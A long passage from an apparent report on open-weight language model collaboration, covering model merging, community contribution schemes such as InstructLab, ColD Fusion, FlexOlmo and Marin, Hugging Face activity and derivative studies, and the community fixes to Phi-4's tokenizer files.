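A high rank was weaker evidence of a merge's quality than it seemed. Suppose 100 people submit merges that would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and the test has 1,000 questions. If the merges' mistakes were independent, the top scorer would typically get between 73% and 74% by luck. Merges of the same parents make many of the same mistakes, so luck would raise the top score by less, but the increase could still be as large as the gains of about one point that Hitit and colleagues measured. Some models also appeared to have been trained on the test questions, and merging them could carry over the memorised answers.

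Hugging Face let visitors hide merges from the ranking, replaced the tests with harder ones in June 2024, and closed the leaderboard in 2025.

Evolutionary merging faces the same danger, because it searches for whatever scores well. *Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables* (2026) describes a search that used 100 questions to choose merging recipes. The resulting merges did well on questions like those used in development, but on two full benchmarks, with 1,319 and 14,042 questions, no method consistently beat the stronger parent. The parents were also badly matched, since one solved 6.7% of school mathematics problems and the other 36.8%. *Darwin Family* (2026), which reports successes with its own evolutionary method, found little benefit when the parents had similar abilities and made similar mistakes. It recommends parents that differ but remain compatible, though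 such pairs are easier to recognise after merging than before.

### Merging inside the labs

Developers also use merging in official releases, mostly on weights from their own training runs. During training, they regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each batch of data shifts the weights slightly, and averaging several late checkpoints smooths out some of that movement.

The released base version of A.X K2, a South Korean language model, is an average of its last six checkpoints, weighted toward the later ones. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the merged model was consistently stronger than any single checkpoint from that stretch of training and required no extra training. The 120-billion-parameter base model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) is also a merge of its own checkpoints.

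*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a much smaller model, whose developers trained three copies of one checkpoint specifically to merge them. Each copy was trained on the same high-quality text, but in a different order and with different settings. The developers released the average of the three, which did better on a mathematics test than any of them.

Merging doesn't always help. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a series of checkpoint merges that slightly improved some German results but worsened results elsewhere. The model's developers released the unmerged checkpoint.

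Some labs also merge specialist models. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere used merging to combine expert-level skills in several subjects in one official model. Hitit and colleagues note that the merged model kept much of the specialists' performance but did not exceed it. Merging could still help Cohere because different teams can work on different skills at the same time and combine the results later.

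These releases show that merged weights can be good enough for an official version. But the labs had big advantages over someone merging downloaded models. They knew exactly how they had trained each model, could retrain one that didn't merge well, and could continue training after the merge.

### Compared with merging code

Merging weights resembles merging code. When Git combines two branches, it finds their most recent common ancestor, works out what each branch changed and applies both sets of changes. Task arithmetic does the same with weights. In both cases, a third person can combine the work of people who have never spoken to each other.

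Git and model merging handle overlapping changes differently. Few kernel patches overlap, and when they do, Git leaves a person to resolve the conflict. Measurements by Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that two full fine-tunes on example answers would overlap on at least 70% of the weights. No person could resolve billions of conflicts one by one, so model merging uses a formula to resolve them all.

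The order and number of contributions also matter more in model merging than in software. A software maintainer accepts patches one at a time over many years. Cai and colleagues merged Qwen3-4B specialists in a similar way, starting with one and adding the other four in turn. With plain averaging, the result was 12% worse than merging all five at once. Adding the last specialist, for tool use, hardly improved tool use and cut average performance from 74% of the specialists' level to 58%.

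Removing a contribution can also be awkward. Anyone who still has a task vector can subtract it from a merge made with task arithmetic, but in a TIES merge, each fine-tune affects which of the others' changes are kept. In the four-weight example, removing A would bring back B's discarded change to the fourth weight.

Merged weights also lack the kind of history that Git keeps, unless the publisher supplies one. *Souper-Model* (2025) argues that publishers should describe how they merged a model and test it for new biases. It warns that without that description, researchers who study the model's inner workings could draw the wrong conclusions.

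The need for a common ancestor also limits how long contributions can accumulate. Kernel developers have built on the same code for decades, but each time a model's developer starts again from new random weights, the community has to build a new stock of compatible fine-tunes. Researchers are trying to loosen this restriction, for instance in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026), but merges of language models still generally begin with one base model.

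A merge usually produces another derivative. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model for office work made by averaging two descendants of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its developers checked beforehand that the corresponding parts of the two models lined up, and afterwards that the saved file matched the calculated average. The result is a separate model with its own name, and Alibaba's official version is unchanged. The official releases of A.X K2, Limite 1B and Nemotron 3 Super were also merges, but they combined only weights that their own developers had trained.

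## Projects that tried to accept outside contributions to a shared model

A few projects have tried to incorporate outsiders' work into a shared model. Contributors to InstructLab sent written examples, while the ColD Fusion experiment combined fine-tuned weights. FlexOlmo lets contributors train separate parts of a model, and contributors to Marin propose changes to its training process.

### InstructLab: contributing examples

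IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched InstructLab in May 2024. Red Hat said that anyone who fine-tuned an open model was in effect forking it, with no way to get the improvement back into the original. Brad Topol, an IBM engineer on the project, said in an interview for *Democratizing AI* (Ciortea, 2024) that executives at both companies hoped a community could share its improvements instead of producing many variants of the same model.

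InstructLab accepted contributions in the form of training examples. A user who found that a model was bad at suggesting synonyms, for example, would write at least five questions with good answers and save them in YAML, a text format that both people and programs can read. A second file recorded who wrote the material and where it came from. The project called this kind of contribution a "skill". To teach the model facts, which the project called "knowledge", a user also supplied a document containing them. All contributions went into a "taxonomy", a tree of folders arranged by subject.

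The user could first test her examples by using InstructLab's software to train a rough version of the improved model on a laptop. If the result was better, she could send her files to the project as a pull request.

Five examples are too few to change a model much, so InstructLab used a method from IBM Research called LAB, short for Large-scale Alignment for chatBots. A "teacher" model generates many more examples like them. For the synonym skill, it uses only the examples in that skill's folder, which helps keep the new questions on topic. For knowledge, it generates questions and answers from the contributor's document, then checks whether they are safe and whether the source material supports them.

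The model being improved trains first on knowledge, with short examples before longer ones, and then on skills. At each later stage it also retrains on some earlier examples, which makes it less likely to forget them.

This approach avoids two of the problems with sending weights. A reviewer can read five questions and answers, and the project can reuse them when it changes its base model. But the reviewer can't predict all the effects of training, because the teacher model generates most of the training data. If one answer is wrong, the teacher model may repeat the mistake in many of its examples.

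### How many contributions InstructLab accepted

Teams from Red Hat and IBM decided which pull requests to merge, according to InstructLab's instructions for contributors. An analyst at RedMonk, which has both companies as customers, asked in tecosystems' *InstructLab* (2024) whether the industry had the licences and procedures to manage contributions from so many people. Software projects have decades of experience with ownership of code, but contributions to a model can contain almost any kind of material.

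IBM built a bot to help with the screening. According to *OneShield* (2025), it checked each pull request for content such as abuse or private information and held suspicious ones for a team of about ten people to review. The bot had checked more than 1,200 pull requests when the paper was written, and the team had confirmed potential violations in 8.25% of them, or roughly 100. The bot couldn't replace the team. Its self-harm detector caught every real case among the questions that contributors had submitted, but only about 30% of the questions it flagged were real.

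InstructLab does not appear to have published how many of the 1,200 submitted pull requests it accepted. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / instructlab / instructlab issue stats* lists 1,002 merged pull requests out of 1,650, but these were changes to the project's software, and bots had opened 220 of the 1,650. The taxonomy itself had 1,189 forks and only 257 stars in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Having so many more forks than stars is consistent with people copying the taxonomy to prepare contributions, but it doesn't show how many of those contributions were accepted.

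### One community model

At the launch, Red Hat promised regular releases of models built with community contributions. IBM donated and maintained the computers for retraining them.

InstructLab's *Community Model Build Process* describes how maintainers built a release in December 2024. A maintainer chose a set of pull requests, added them to the taxonomy on the build machine, and included the project's previously published community dataset. The machine, which had eight Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics processors, generated the new examples, trained the model and tested its general knowledge and writing. The maintainers wanted a score of about 7.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench, in which another model grades the answers. They could also test the model on the subjects of particular contributions and compare the results with an earlier model's.

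InstructLab produced an 8-billion-weight model based on IBM's Granite 3.0. The *Model Card for Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community* describes it as the first release in a community-driven series. Every model was to have a public base model, public or community-made data, and a reproducible method.

No second model in the series appeared. In June 2026, InstructLab's Hugging Face page listed seven models, only one of which had the community label. The project had last updated that model on 18 December 2024. The other six were three older models and compressed copies of them. Some of these may also contain outsiders' work, since IBM regularly rebuilt a model called Merlinite, according to the early instructions for contributors. The page showed 20 recent downloads for the community model and about 9,400 for Granite 7B Lab, one of the older models.

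On 2 September 2025, InstructLab announced that it would split into separate components and become primarily a toolkit for tuning models. It cited "evolving technical needs" and a wish to make the software easier to use and maintain, and said that separate components could develop faster. The project thanked people who had contributed knowledge and invited them to contribute to the components in their new locations.

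InstructLab has since archived its core, taxonomy and community repositories, so people can read and copy them but can't submit changes. The repository for the *Taxonomy Schema*, which defined the format of contributions, became read-only a week after the announcement. The taxonomy has an open-source licence, so anyone can still reuse its examples, but they would have to arrange the training themselves.

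### ColD Fusion: averaging in rounds

Colin Raffel, who had proposed building models the way people build open-source software, helped to test a more direct way of combining contributions in *ColD Fusion* (Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues, 2023). Each contributor downloads the shared model, fine-tunes it on their own data and sends back the weights, without having to share the data. A central repository averages the weights it receives, and the average becomes the base model for the next round.

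Repeating the process recovers some of what averaging loses. In the earlier example, averaging eight fine-tunes cut the Welsh fine-tune's change to a weight from 0.08 to 0.01. With ColD Fusion, the Welsh contributor starts the next round from the new value and can raise it to the target again. Each average then closes an eighth of the remaining gap, so after ten rounds the weight has risen by about 0.059, or 74% of the full change. This assumes that the Welsh contributor takes part in every round and that nobody else's data lowers the weight.

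The researchers tested the method on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights that people usually fine-tuned to classify text. They used 35 datasets and simulated the contributors. Each contributor kept a separate final layer for its own task and shared the rest of the model.

Fine-tuning the shared model on one of these tasks gave results that were on average 2.33 percentage points better than fine-tuning the original, with no change to the model's design. The shared model was also a better starting point for datasets not used in its training, so contributors could benefit from one another's work on different tasks.

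The experiment supports the idea that a base model can improve through repeated contributions of weights. But RoBERTa was tiny compared with today's chat models, and classifying text is a much narrower job than answering any question from a user. The researchers also controlled all the contributors. A public version would need some defence against careless or hostile contributors, because a bad contribution would affect the base model everyone uses in the next round.

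### FlexOlmo: keeping contributions separate

A newspaper might be willing to improve a shared model with its archive, but only if it can keep the archive private and withdraw later. Averaging contributors' changes makes withdrawal difficult because it mixes them together. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) puts each contributor's changes in a separate part of the model. The project came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that also makes the OLMo models.

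FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of an ordinary language model has one large block of weights, called a feed-forward block, that processes every fragment of text. A mixture-of-experts model has several of these blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects which to use for each fragment. Developers normally train the experts and router together.

Researchers had already found a way to train the experts separately. In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), a group at Meta trained copies of a model on different subjects, combined their feed-forward blocks as experts, and averaged most of the remaining weights. But they then had to train the combined model on data from all the subjects so that the router could learn which expert to use. This step is a problem if contributors won't share their data.

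FlexOlmo's method avoids it:

1. The organisers train a model on public data and give each contributor a copy.
2. The contributor adds a second expert, which starts as a copy of the public one, and trains it on private data. The public expert and the rest of the original model stay fixed.
3. The contributor sends back the new expert with a router vector, a list of numbers that indicates what kind of text the expert should handle.
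4. The organisers put all the contributors' experts into one model and their vectors into its router.

Every contributor trains an expert to work alongside the same fixed public model, so experts from different contributors can work together without having been trained together.

The router vector begins as a numerical summary of the contributor's documents, which another model produces, and the contributor refines it during training. To choose experts, the router compares each vector with the model's internal representation of the text. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. In this invented example, the text is represented by (0.6, 0.8):

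| Expert | Router vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70 |
| News | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60 |
| Code | (0, 1) | 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 |

If the model uses two experts at a time, it selects the code and public experts. If the owner of the code expert withdraws, the organisers can delete that expert and its vector without retraining anything. The other scores stay the same, so the model uses the public and news experts instead.

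The researchers assembled seven datasets, including news, creative writing, code and mathematics, to stand in for private collections. Their largest model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them for any one fragment of text. Across 31 tests, adding the experts improved on the public model's scores by a relative average of 41%, which would take a score of 30% to about 42%.

Some improvement over the public model was likely, since the experts had learned from data it lacked, so comparisons with other ways of using the same data are more informative. FlexOlmo did 10.1% better on average than earlier merging methods. It also beat a standard mixture-of-experts model that the researchers trained on the combined data with the same amount of computation. When they removed the news expert, performance fell on news tasks but changed little elsewhere.

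Contributing to FlexOlmo takes far more work than writing five questions for InstructLab. Each contributor has to train billions of weights, and each new expert makes the combined model larger. The organisers cannot see the private data or interpret the weights, so they have to judge an expert by testing it. If they replace the public model, contributors may need to train their experts again.

Even when contributors keep their data private, others may still be able to recover some of it from the model. When the researchers tried to extract training documents from a model with the mathematics expert, they recovered about 0.7% of those they tested. They suggest that contributors with sensitive data use training methods that limit what a model can memorise. Contributors can withdraw an expert from the official model, but this doesn't delete it from copies that people have already downloaded.

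Two papers extended the approach in 2026. *FlexMoRE* replaces many of FlexOlmo's full-size experts with low-rank versions, which work much like adapters. This cut a 33-billion-weight model to about 11 billion weights and slightly raised its average score. *Train Separately, Merge Together* applies the idea to the later stages of training, with separate experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety. Its developers could upgrade one expert without retraining the others, but had to train the router briefly after combining the experts.

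### Marin: proposing changes to the training

Researchers at Stanford University launched Marin in May 2025 as an "open lab" for building language models. They publish the data, code and finished weights, and do much of the work in public. Outsiders can comment on an experiment before it begins and watch the results as they come in.

A proposed experiment starts as an entry in the project's public list on GitHub, where the proposer explains the idea and the expected result. Someone then submits a pull request with the code to run it. Anyone can review the plan, but the maintainers decide whether to approve the experiment and run it on their computers. The entry stays public even if the experiment fails, so others can avoid repeating it.

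Outsiders can also suggest training data for Marin or enter a "speedrun", a contest to train the best small model with a given amount of computation. Entrants can use their own hardware. Google supplied the processors for Marin's large training runs through a programme that gives researchers free access to its chips.

This process resembles the kernel's more closely than the other schemes do. Maintainers can read a change to the training code and test it on a small model before using it on a large one. This test is less reliable than compiling a kernel patch, though, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

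An accepted change usually has to wait for a training run. Marin's team shortened this wait with its first large model, Marin 8B, by changing the data and settings several times during training. The team trained the model on 12.7 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and the finished base model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model on 14 of 19 standard tests.

Marin 32B followed in October 2025. Its error jumped repeatedly during training, and the team eventually had to change the architecture partway through. They published an account of the problem and their fix, which other developers could use in their own training.

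Stanford researchers led both of these large runs, so the models are good evidence that a project can develop a competitive model in public, but weaker evidence that outsiders can do a large share of the work. A contributor whose idea goes into the training still gets a better shared model, along with public records of how the developers used the idea.

### Review, payment and what contributors get back

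The four schemes divide the work differently:

| | Who reviews contributions | Who pays for computing | What contributors get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructLab | Teams from IBM and Red Hat | IBM, for the shared model | One release with the community label, in December 2024 |
| ColD Fusion | Nobody independent; the researchers simulated the contributors | Each contributor, for fine-tuning; averaging needs little | A better base model after each round, in an experiment |
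| FlexOlmo | Whoever assembles the model | Ai2 for the public model; each contributor for an expert | A model with everyone's experts, so far shown with stand-in datasets |
| Marin | Anyone can comment; maintainers decide | Google for the large runs; speedrun entrants can use their own hardware | Later official models, if the maintainers adopt the change |

InstructLab is the best evidence that outsiders will contribute if the task is small enough. It received more than 1,200 pull requests in little more than a year, a substantial number even allowing for poor submissions and any from IBM or Red Hat employees. But contributors depended on the two companies to turn their examples into a new model, and the companies did this under the community label only once.

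Accepting a software patch also takes a maintainer's time, but including it in the next release takes almost no extra computation. A contribution to InstructLab or Marin reaches users only when someone pays for more training. ColD Fusion and FlexOlmo reduce the project's own training costs by having contributors do most of the additional training. That suits a company or university with its own processors, but it would exclude most people who could write five good questions for InstructLab.

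## What the records of Hugging Face show about collaboration on models

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository much like one on GitHub. The repository holds the weights, a history of changes to the files, and a documentation page called a model card. A "Community" tab holds discussions and pull requests, so anyone can ask the owner a question or propose a change. On 28 February 2026 the site had more than 2.6 million public models, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). If people improved these models together as they improve software, much of that work should be recorded on the site.

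### Activity on model pages

Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected the records of 1,122,334 models from 247,838 authors, covering May 2022 to December 2024. Only 94,997 of the models (8.5%) had received a comment or pull request.

The pages with some activity rarely had much. On average, 1.96 people took part and activity lasted 43.49 days. These averages must leave out models with no activity, because the 317,669 comments and pull requests come to only about 0.3 per model across the site. Bots and stray late comments lengthen the average duration, but publication was growing fast when the data ended, so many models were too new to have a long history.

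Choksi and colleagues also aligned the models with at least 100 days of activity by the week of their first comment. The numbers of comments and participants peaked almost immediately, dropped steeply for about 50 days and then stayed low. The decline was more consistent for larger communities. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if activity rises every week, −1 if it falls every week, and near 0 without a trend. Models with more than 100 participants generally scored below −0.3. Popular software projects, by contrast, usually last longer than obscure ones.

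Much of the discussion is technical support, with many comments coming from people who can't get a model to run on their own computers. On the page for Whisper-large-v2, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, one Hugging Face employee who helped users with technical questions wrote 29% of the comments. On the page for Llama 3 8B, a thread about refused requests for access received 53 responses. Outsiders' pull requests often changed only the documentation. A user can add a missing instruction to a model card in a few minutes, but has no comparable way to correct the mistakes a model makes in Welsh.

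Earlier studies found that most people on the site work alone. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, examined 348,181 model repositories and found that 89% of developers had no recorded collaboration. Castaño and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, found an average of 1.18 authors per model. Changes to the models were mostly meant to improve performance or keep up with new technology, whereas software maintainers spend more of their time fixing bugs and adding features.

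Low average activity alone doesn't distinguish models from software. Osborne and colleagues point out that activity on GitHub is also very uneven, and around half of GitHub forks never return any code. The difference is clearer among the most popular projects. The Linux kernel has attracted more developers as it has aged, while most of the discussion of a popular model ends within two months.

### Moving to each new release

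People who stop discussing a model often start discussing another. Choksi and colleagues followed models labelled for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. Activity on a model's page jumped at its release and then collapsed, before jumping again on the page of the next release. The researchers call such communities "nomadic" and found similar patterns among models for art, finance and role-playing. Much of the activity around one role-playing program followed the releases of a single user who posted compressed chatbots.

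The whole site grew throughout the period the data covers. The last three months had almost nine times as many comments and about fifteen times as many new models as the first three.

Choksi and colleagues compare this to a software community going through a hostile fork every 50 days, each as complete as the move from OpenOffice.org to LibreOffice. The comparison conveys the pace well, but the reasons for leaving differ. LibreOffice's founders distrusted Oracle, and they took the code with them. People usually leave a model because a better one has come out, and the new model's weights contain none of the changes they made to the old one.

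Leaving a model also takes less work than leaving a software framework. Choksi and colleagues cite research in which moving to a new framework took web developers at least as long as they had spent using the old one. Someone who chats with a model on a laptop may only need to download another file, though a company that has fine-tuned its own version has more to redo.

Choksi and colleagues conclude that forking gives a model's users little leverage, because the community has usually moved on before people can organise around a fork. Users can easily switch to another model, though, which may still put pressure on developers. Hugging Face (2026) notes in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that organisations that stop improving their models tend to lose users quickly. This gives developers a strong reason to release better models, but much less reason to listen to the people who adapt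 them.

### Geneformer and BLOOM

A few models keep a community over time. To find them, Choksi and colleagues counted how many different people were active on each model's page each week, then added up the weekly counts. A page where the same ten people are active every week for ten weeks scores 100, while a page where fifty people appear in a single week scores 50.

Geneformer, which analyses patterns of gene activity in cells, was one of the highest-ranked models. Outsiders' pull requests included substantial technical changes as well as corrections to the documentation. The model's maintainer, who represents a group of researchers, answered requests for missing code and data.

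Geneformer was the only model in the top group that Choksi and colleagues classed as fully open, meaning that outsiders could see how it was trained and use it without restrictions. Openness may have helped, but one case can't establish that, especially since Geneformer also has a narrow scientific purpose, users who work on related problems, and a maintainer who replies to them.

A model's page can be busy without any shared development. OrangeMix, a model one person made to generate anime pictures, also ranked highly. Its users exchanged tips on writing prompts and asked whether they could use the pictures commercially.

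Collaboration can also happen before a model is released. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 70 countries helped to create BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion weights, and its training data. The BigScience project released it in July 2022. The volunteers could influence the choice of data and the training, unlike people who download the finished weights. Yet Castaño and colleagues found no more than about 20 people working on any one model repository, including BLOOM's, so BLOOM's repository records only a small part of the volunteers' work.

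Model pages also don't record work done on other sites. Developers often keep training code on GitHub and talk on Discord or Reddit. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has an active community of contributors who use Hugging Face mainly to store weights.

The records that Choksi and colleagues used also leave out most of what people do with the weights. A model whose page shows no activity could have hundreds of derivatives, each in its own repository.

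### Family trees of models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these derivatives among 1.86 million models. People who publish a derivative on Hugging Face can add a label identifying the parent model and whether they fine-tuned it, compressed it, merged it or made an adapter for it. The researchers used these labels to build family trees of models.

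IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had a family of 147 models. The base model had 18 direct children: 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own, and the other 128 models in the family, which spanned five generations, all descended from those two.

Laufer and colleagues measured the shape of the trees by the average number of steps between two models. If a base model has 100 derivatives, all made directly from it, most pairs of models are two steps apart and the average is just under 2. If each derivative was instead made from the one before it, the models form a chain and the average is 34. Many of the real trees had low averages, so they looked more like the first case, in which one developer releases a model and many people adapt it separately.

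Some families are much deeper, with models nearly 40 generations from the original. This depth could mean that people are building on one another's work, or that one person published each stage of an experiment as a separate model.

The researchers recorded 191,072 links from a parent model to its fine-tune, and 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child. Each fine-tune in these trees has only one parent, so an estimated 21% of them were made from another fine-tune. By the same method, about 6% were at least three steps from the start of their tree.

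Even 21% probably overstates how often people build on outsiders' work. Developers commonly release a base model along with their own fine-tune of it for chat, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Anyone who trains the Instruct version further has made a fine-tune of a fine-tune, but both earlier models came from Meta.

The trees are also incomplete, because Laufer and colleagues could include only relationships that people had recorded. They treated different sizes of the same model as separate families, since each size usually has its own base.

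### Fewer languages and shorter documentation

Laufer and colleagues then compared the information that people publish about parent and child models, such as the languages listed for each. If each fine-tune differed from its parent at random, two children of the same parent would usually be less like each other than like the parent. The researchers found instead that siblings were more like each other than like the parent. This would happen, for example, if a base model listed ten languages and five people published fine-tunes of it that each listed only English.

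Much as in this example, large base models tend to list many languages, while their fine-tunes list only one or a few, usually including English. Across the site, more than 75% of the models that list any language include English, and Chinese comes second at 4.4%. The labels record what publishers say their models support, so a fine-tune labelled as English may still be able to write French. Even so, they suggest that the Welsh fine-tune is unusual, and that most people adapt models for users the original already served well.

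Derivatives also have shorter documentation, with model cards about half as long as their parents' on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card may be enough for a compressed copy, which works much like the original. It is a bigger problem for a fine-tune, because a developer who wants to reproduce the improvement needs to know what data and settings its maker used.

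### Who makes the base models and who adapts them

By one count of downloads, individual users' models were downloaded slightly more than companies' models on Hugging Face in 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, made between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted each user at most once a day for each model and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Companies' models received 69% of downloads up to the end of 2022 but only 37% in 2025, while the share going to individual users' models rose from 17% to 39%.

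Image generators played a large part in this change. After Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, thousands of people made adapters and fine-tunes that reproduced particular artistic styles, and gathered them in shared collections. Someone who wants a watercolour effect can download an adapter for it without any action by Stable Diffusion's developer. As with plug-ins, the collection becomes more useful as people add to it, while the base model stays the same.

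Other popular publishers mainly repackage models. Three groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received more than 22% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025. They convert other developers' models into smaller or more convenient files, often for use on personal computers. This is valuable because many people couldn't run the original files. But when lmstudio-community publishes a compressed copy of a Qwen model, Alibaba has still done nearly all the training.

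Longpre and colleagues therefore also credited downloads of derivatives to the developers of their base models. By that count, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 still rose from about 20% to more than half, so repackaging can't explain the whole shift away from large companies. These figures cover every kind of model, including small ones that classify text or find objects in pictures.

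Large language models for chat and programming depend on far fewer developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and recorded which ones people chose as the base for new fine-tunes and adapters.

| Base model's developer | Earlier share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1% in January 2024 | 69% |
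| Meta (Llama) | 44% in August 2024, its peak | 11% |
| Mistral | 57% in December 2023, its peak | At most 4% |

The report gives no separate February figure for Mistral, but European developers together had 4% that month. Chinese developers had 70%, up from 10% in November 2023.

More people now adapt language models, but most of them start with one company's weights. As the leading company changed, people who had adapted Mistral's models in 2023 or Meta's in 2024 had to redo their training if they moved to Qwen.

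### What a large number of derivatives can show

Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that the Qwen family had more than 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 counting every model labelled Qwen. These totals show that people find Qwen useful, but they are much weaker evidence that people are improving it together.

Many derivatives, including 13 of Granite 3.1's 18 direct derivatives, are compressed copies, which are easier to run than the original but no better. Lambert and Brand therefore leave common kinds of compressed re-uploads out of their derivative counts. They also count only derivatives with more than five downloads, although this didn't remove all the spam. Among the most popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined in detail, quantized models received 12.2% of downloads in 2025, compared with 8.8% for models made with adapters and similar methods.

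The branches of a model family seldom rejoin, unlike kernel developers' separate copies of the code. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined, merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. Even when branches are merged, the official version usually stays unchanged.

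Counts of derivative models would be better evidence of collective improvement if they showed how often later models built on outsiders' earlier work and how often the original developer adopted any of that work.

### Do community fine-tunes beat the official versions?

An official developer would have little reason to adopt outsiders' fine-tunes if none were better than its own models. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four families, including full fine-tunes and adapters, to see whether any were better than the official ones. They favoured popular models when choosing which to test, and asked each one up to 2,500 questions on mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and common sense.

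| Family | Models tested | Average score of a randomly chosen model | Best official version | Best model found | Official version's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 479 | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | About 57th |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 650 | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 30th |
| Mistral 7B | 280 | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 62nd |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 617 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 41st |

In every family, dozens of models did better than the official version, but a randomly chosen model did much worse. This agrees with the smaller test by Hitit and colleagues. A low score doesn't always mean that a fine-tune has failed, because the questions don't test some skills it may have improved, such as Welsh.

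Some of the winners' leads are too small to be convincing. On 2,500 questions, chance typically moves a score of about 75% up or down by 0.9 percentage points. The top scorer among hundreds of models has probably been lucky, as on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Luck could account for much of the winning Qwen models' leads of 0.8 and 1.6 points, but not for a lead of 14 points over the official Mistral models. Some winners may also have trained on questions similar to those in the test.

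The best official Mistral model solved 40.6% of the school mathematics problems, while the best derivative solved 80.7%. In the Llama family, the top score on the same kind of problem rose from 83.2% to 96.0%. But the higher Llama score came from an official fine-tune by Nvidia, which has far more computing power and staff than most people who publish on Hugging Face. The Llama result shows that someone other than the original developer can greatly improve a model at one task, but not that volunteers commonly do.

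Most users never find the better models. In the Qwen2.5 3B family, the official versions received more than 80% of downloads. Kahana and colleagues looked at the top-scoring model in each of four families, on each of five subjects and on the combined score. Of these 24 winners, 19 had no performance information in their model cards. Three of the other five reported only results for South-East Asian languages, which were unrelated to the tests they had won.

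Better documentation might help models attract users. *Learning From the Best* compared 66,909 models and found that popular ones had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub. That doesn't prove that longer cards attract users, since large companies tend to produce both good models and good documentation.

Kahana and colleagues also developed a way to search for good derivatives with less testing. When limited to an average of 50 questions per model, their method first tests every model on the same 30 questions. It keeps the best 100 and tests them on more questions, then repeatedly drops the weaker ones and tests the rest further. For the Llama family, this takes about 31,000 answers instead of the 1.5 million needed to give every model the full test. Over 100 trials, the models it chose scored 73.6% on average, compared with 71.3% for the best official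 version and 74.7% for the best model in the family.

Meta could use a search like this to find promising derivatives of Llama. To build a derivative's improvements into its next model, it would still need to find out how the derivative's maker achieved them.

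## What returns to model developers by routes other than weights

Alibaba may never use an outsider's fine-tune of Qwen, but it can still learn from the outsider's work. People who adapt models also find bugs in the files that come with the weights, invent training methods and publish data. If developers use that work, they get something back from releasing their weights.

### Bugs in the files around the weights

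Developers release weights with several short files that people can read and edit like any other code. These files include the tokenizer's settings and a chat template, which puts a conversation into the format the model learned during training. A mistake in one of them can spoil a good model's answers.

Unsloth (2025), a company that makes fine-tuning software, reported several such mistakes in Microsoft's Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights. Phi-4 was supposed to end each reply with an end-of-message marker, but its tokenizer settings specified an end-of-text marker instead, so stray markers could appear after the reply. The programmer Simon Willison had noticed these stray markers in his own experiments, and wrote in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that the company's report explained them.

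Another mistake affected fine-tuning. To train on examples of different lengths together, software fills out the short ones with a padding marker, then ignores the padding when it scores the model's predictions. Phi-4 used the same marker for padding and for the end of a text. Software that ignored the padding therefore ignored the end marker too, so a fine-tuned model might never learn when to stop. Unsloth suggested padding with one of Phi-4's spare markers, which Microsoft had not used in training.

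Unsloth published corrected copies of Phi-4. A Microsoft employee then opened a pull request, *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, to add the changes to the official repository. One user asked whether the new end marker might make the model stop too early or write incoherently. The employee replied that the team was testing for this, partly because the old marker had appeared in Phi-4's pretraining. The employee later merged the changes.

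From then on, everyone who downloaded Phi-4 from Microsoft got the corrected files, just as everyone got the fix for accented file names. In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, a user thanked Microsoft but complained that the fix had taken almost a month. By then many people had faulty copies they would probably never update.

The tests missed a side effect of Unsloth's change. In a later pull request on Hugging Face, a contributor reported that Phi-4 could answer correctly and then continue with unrelated text until it reached the length limit. After the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the model gave the old end-of-text marker a probability of 72% and the end-of-message marker 27%, but the corrected settings made software stop only at the second. The contributor proposed listing both markers in the settings. People could read every line of the change, but they had to run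 the model to discover the side effect.

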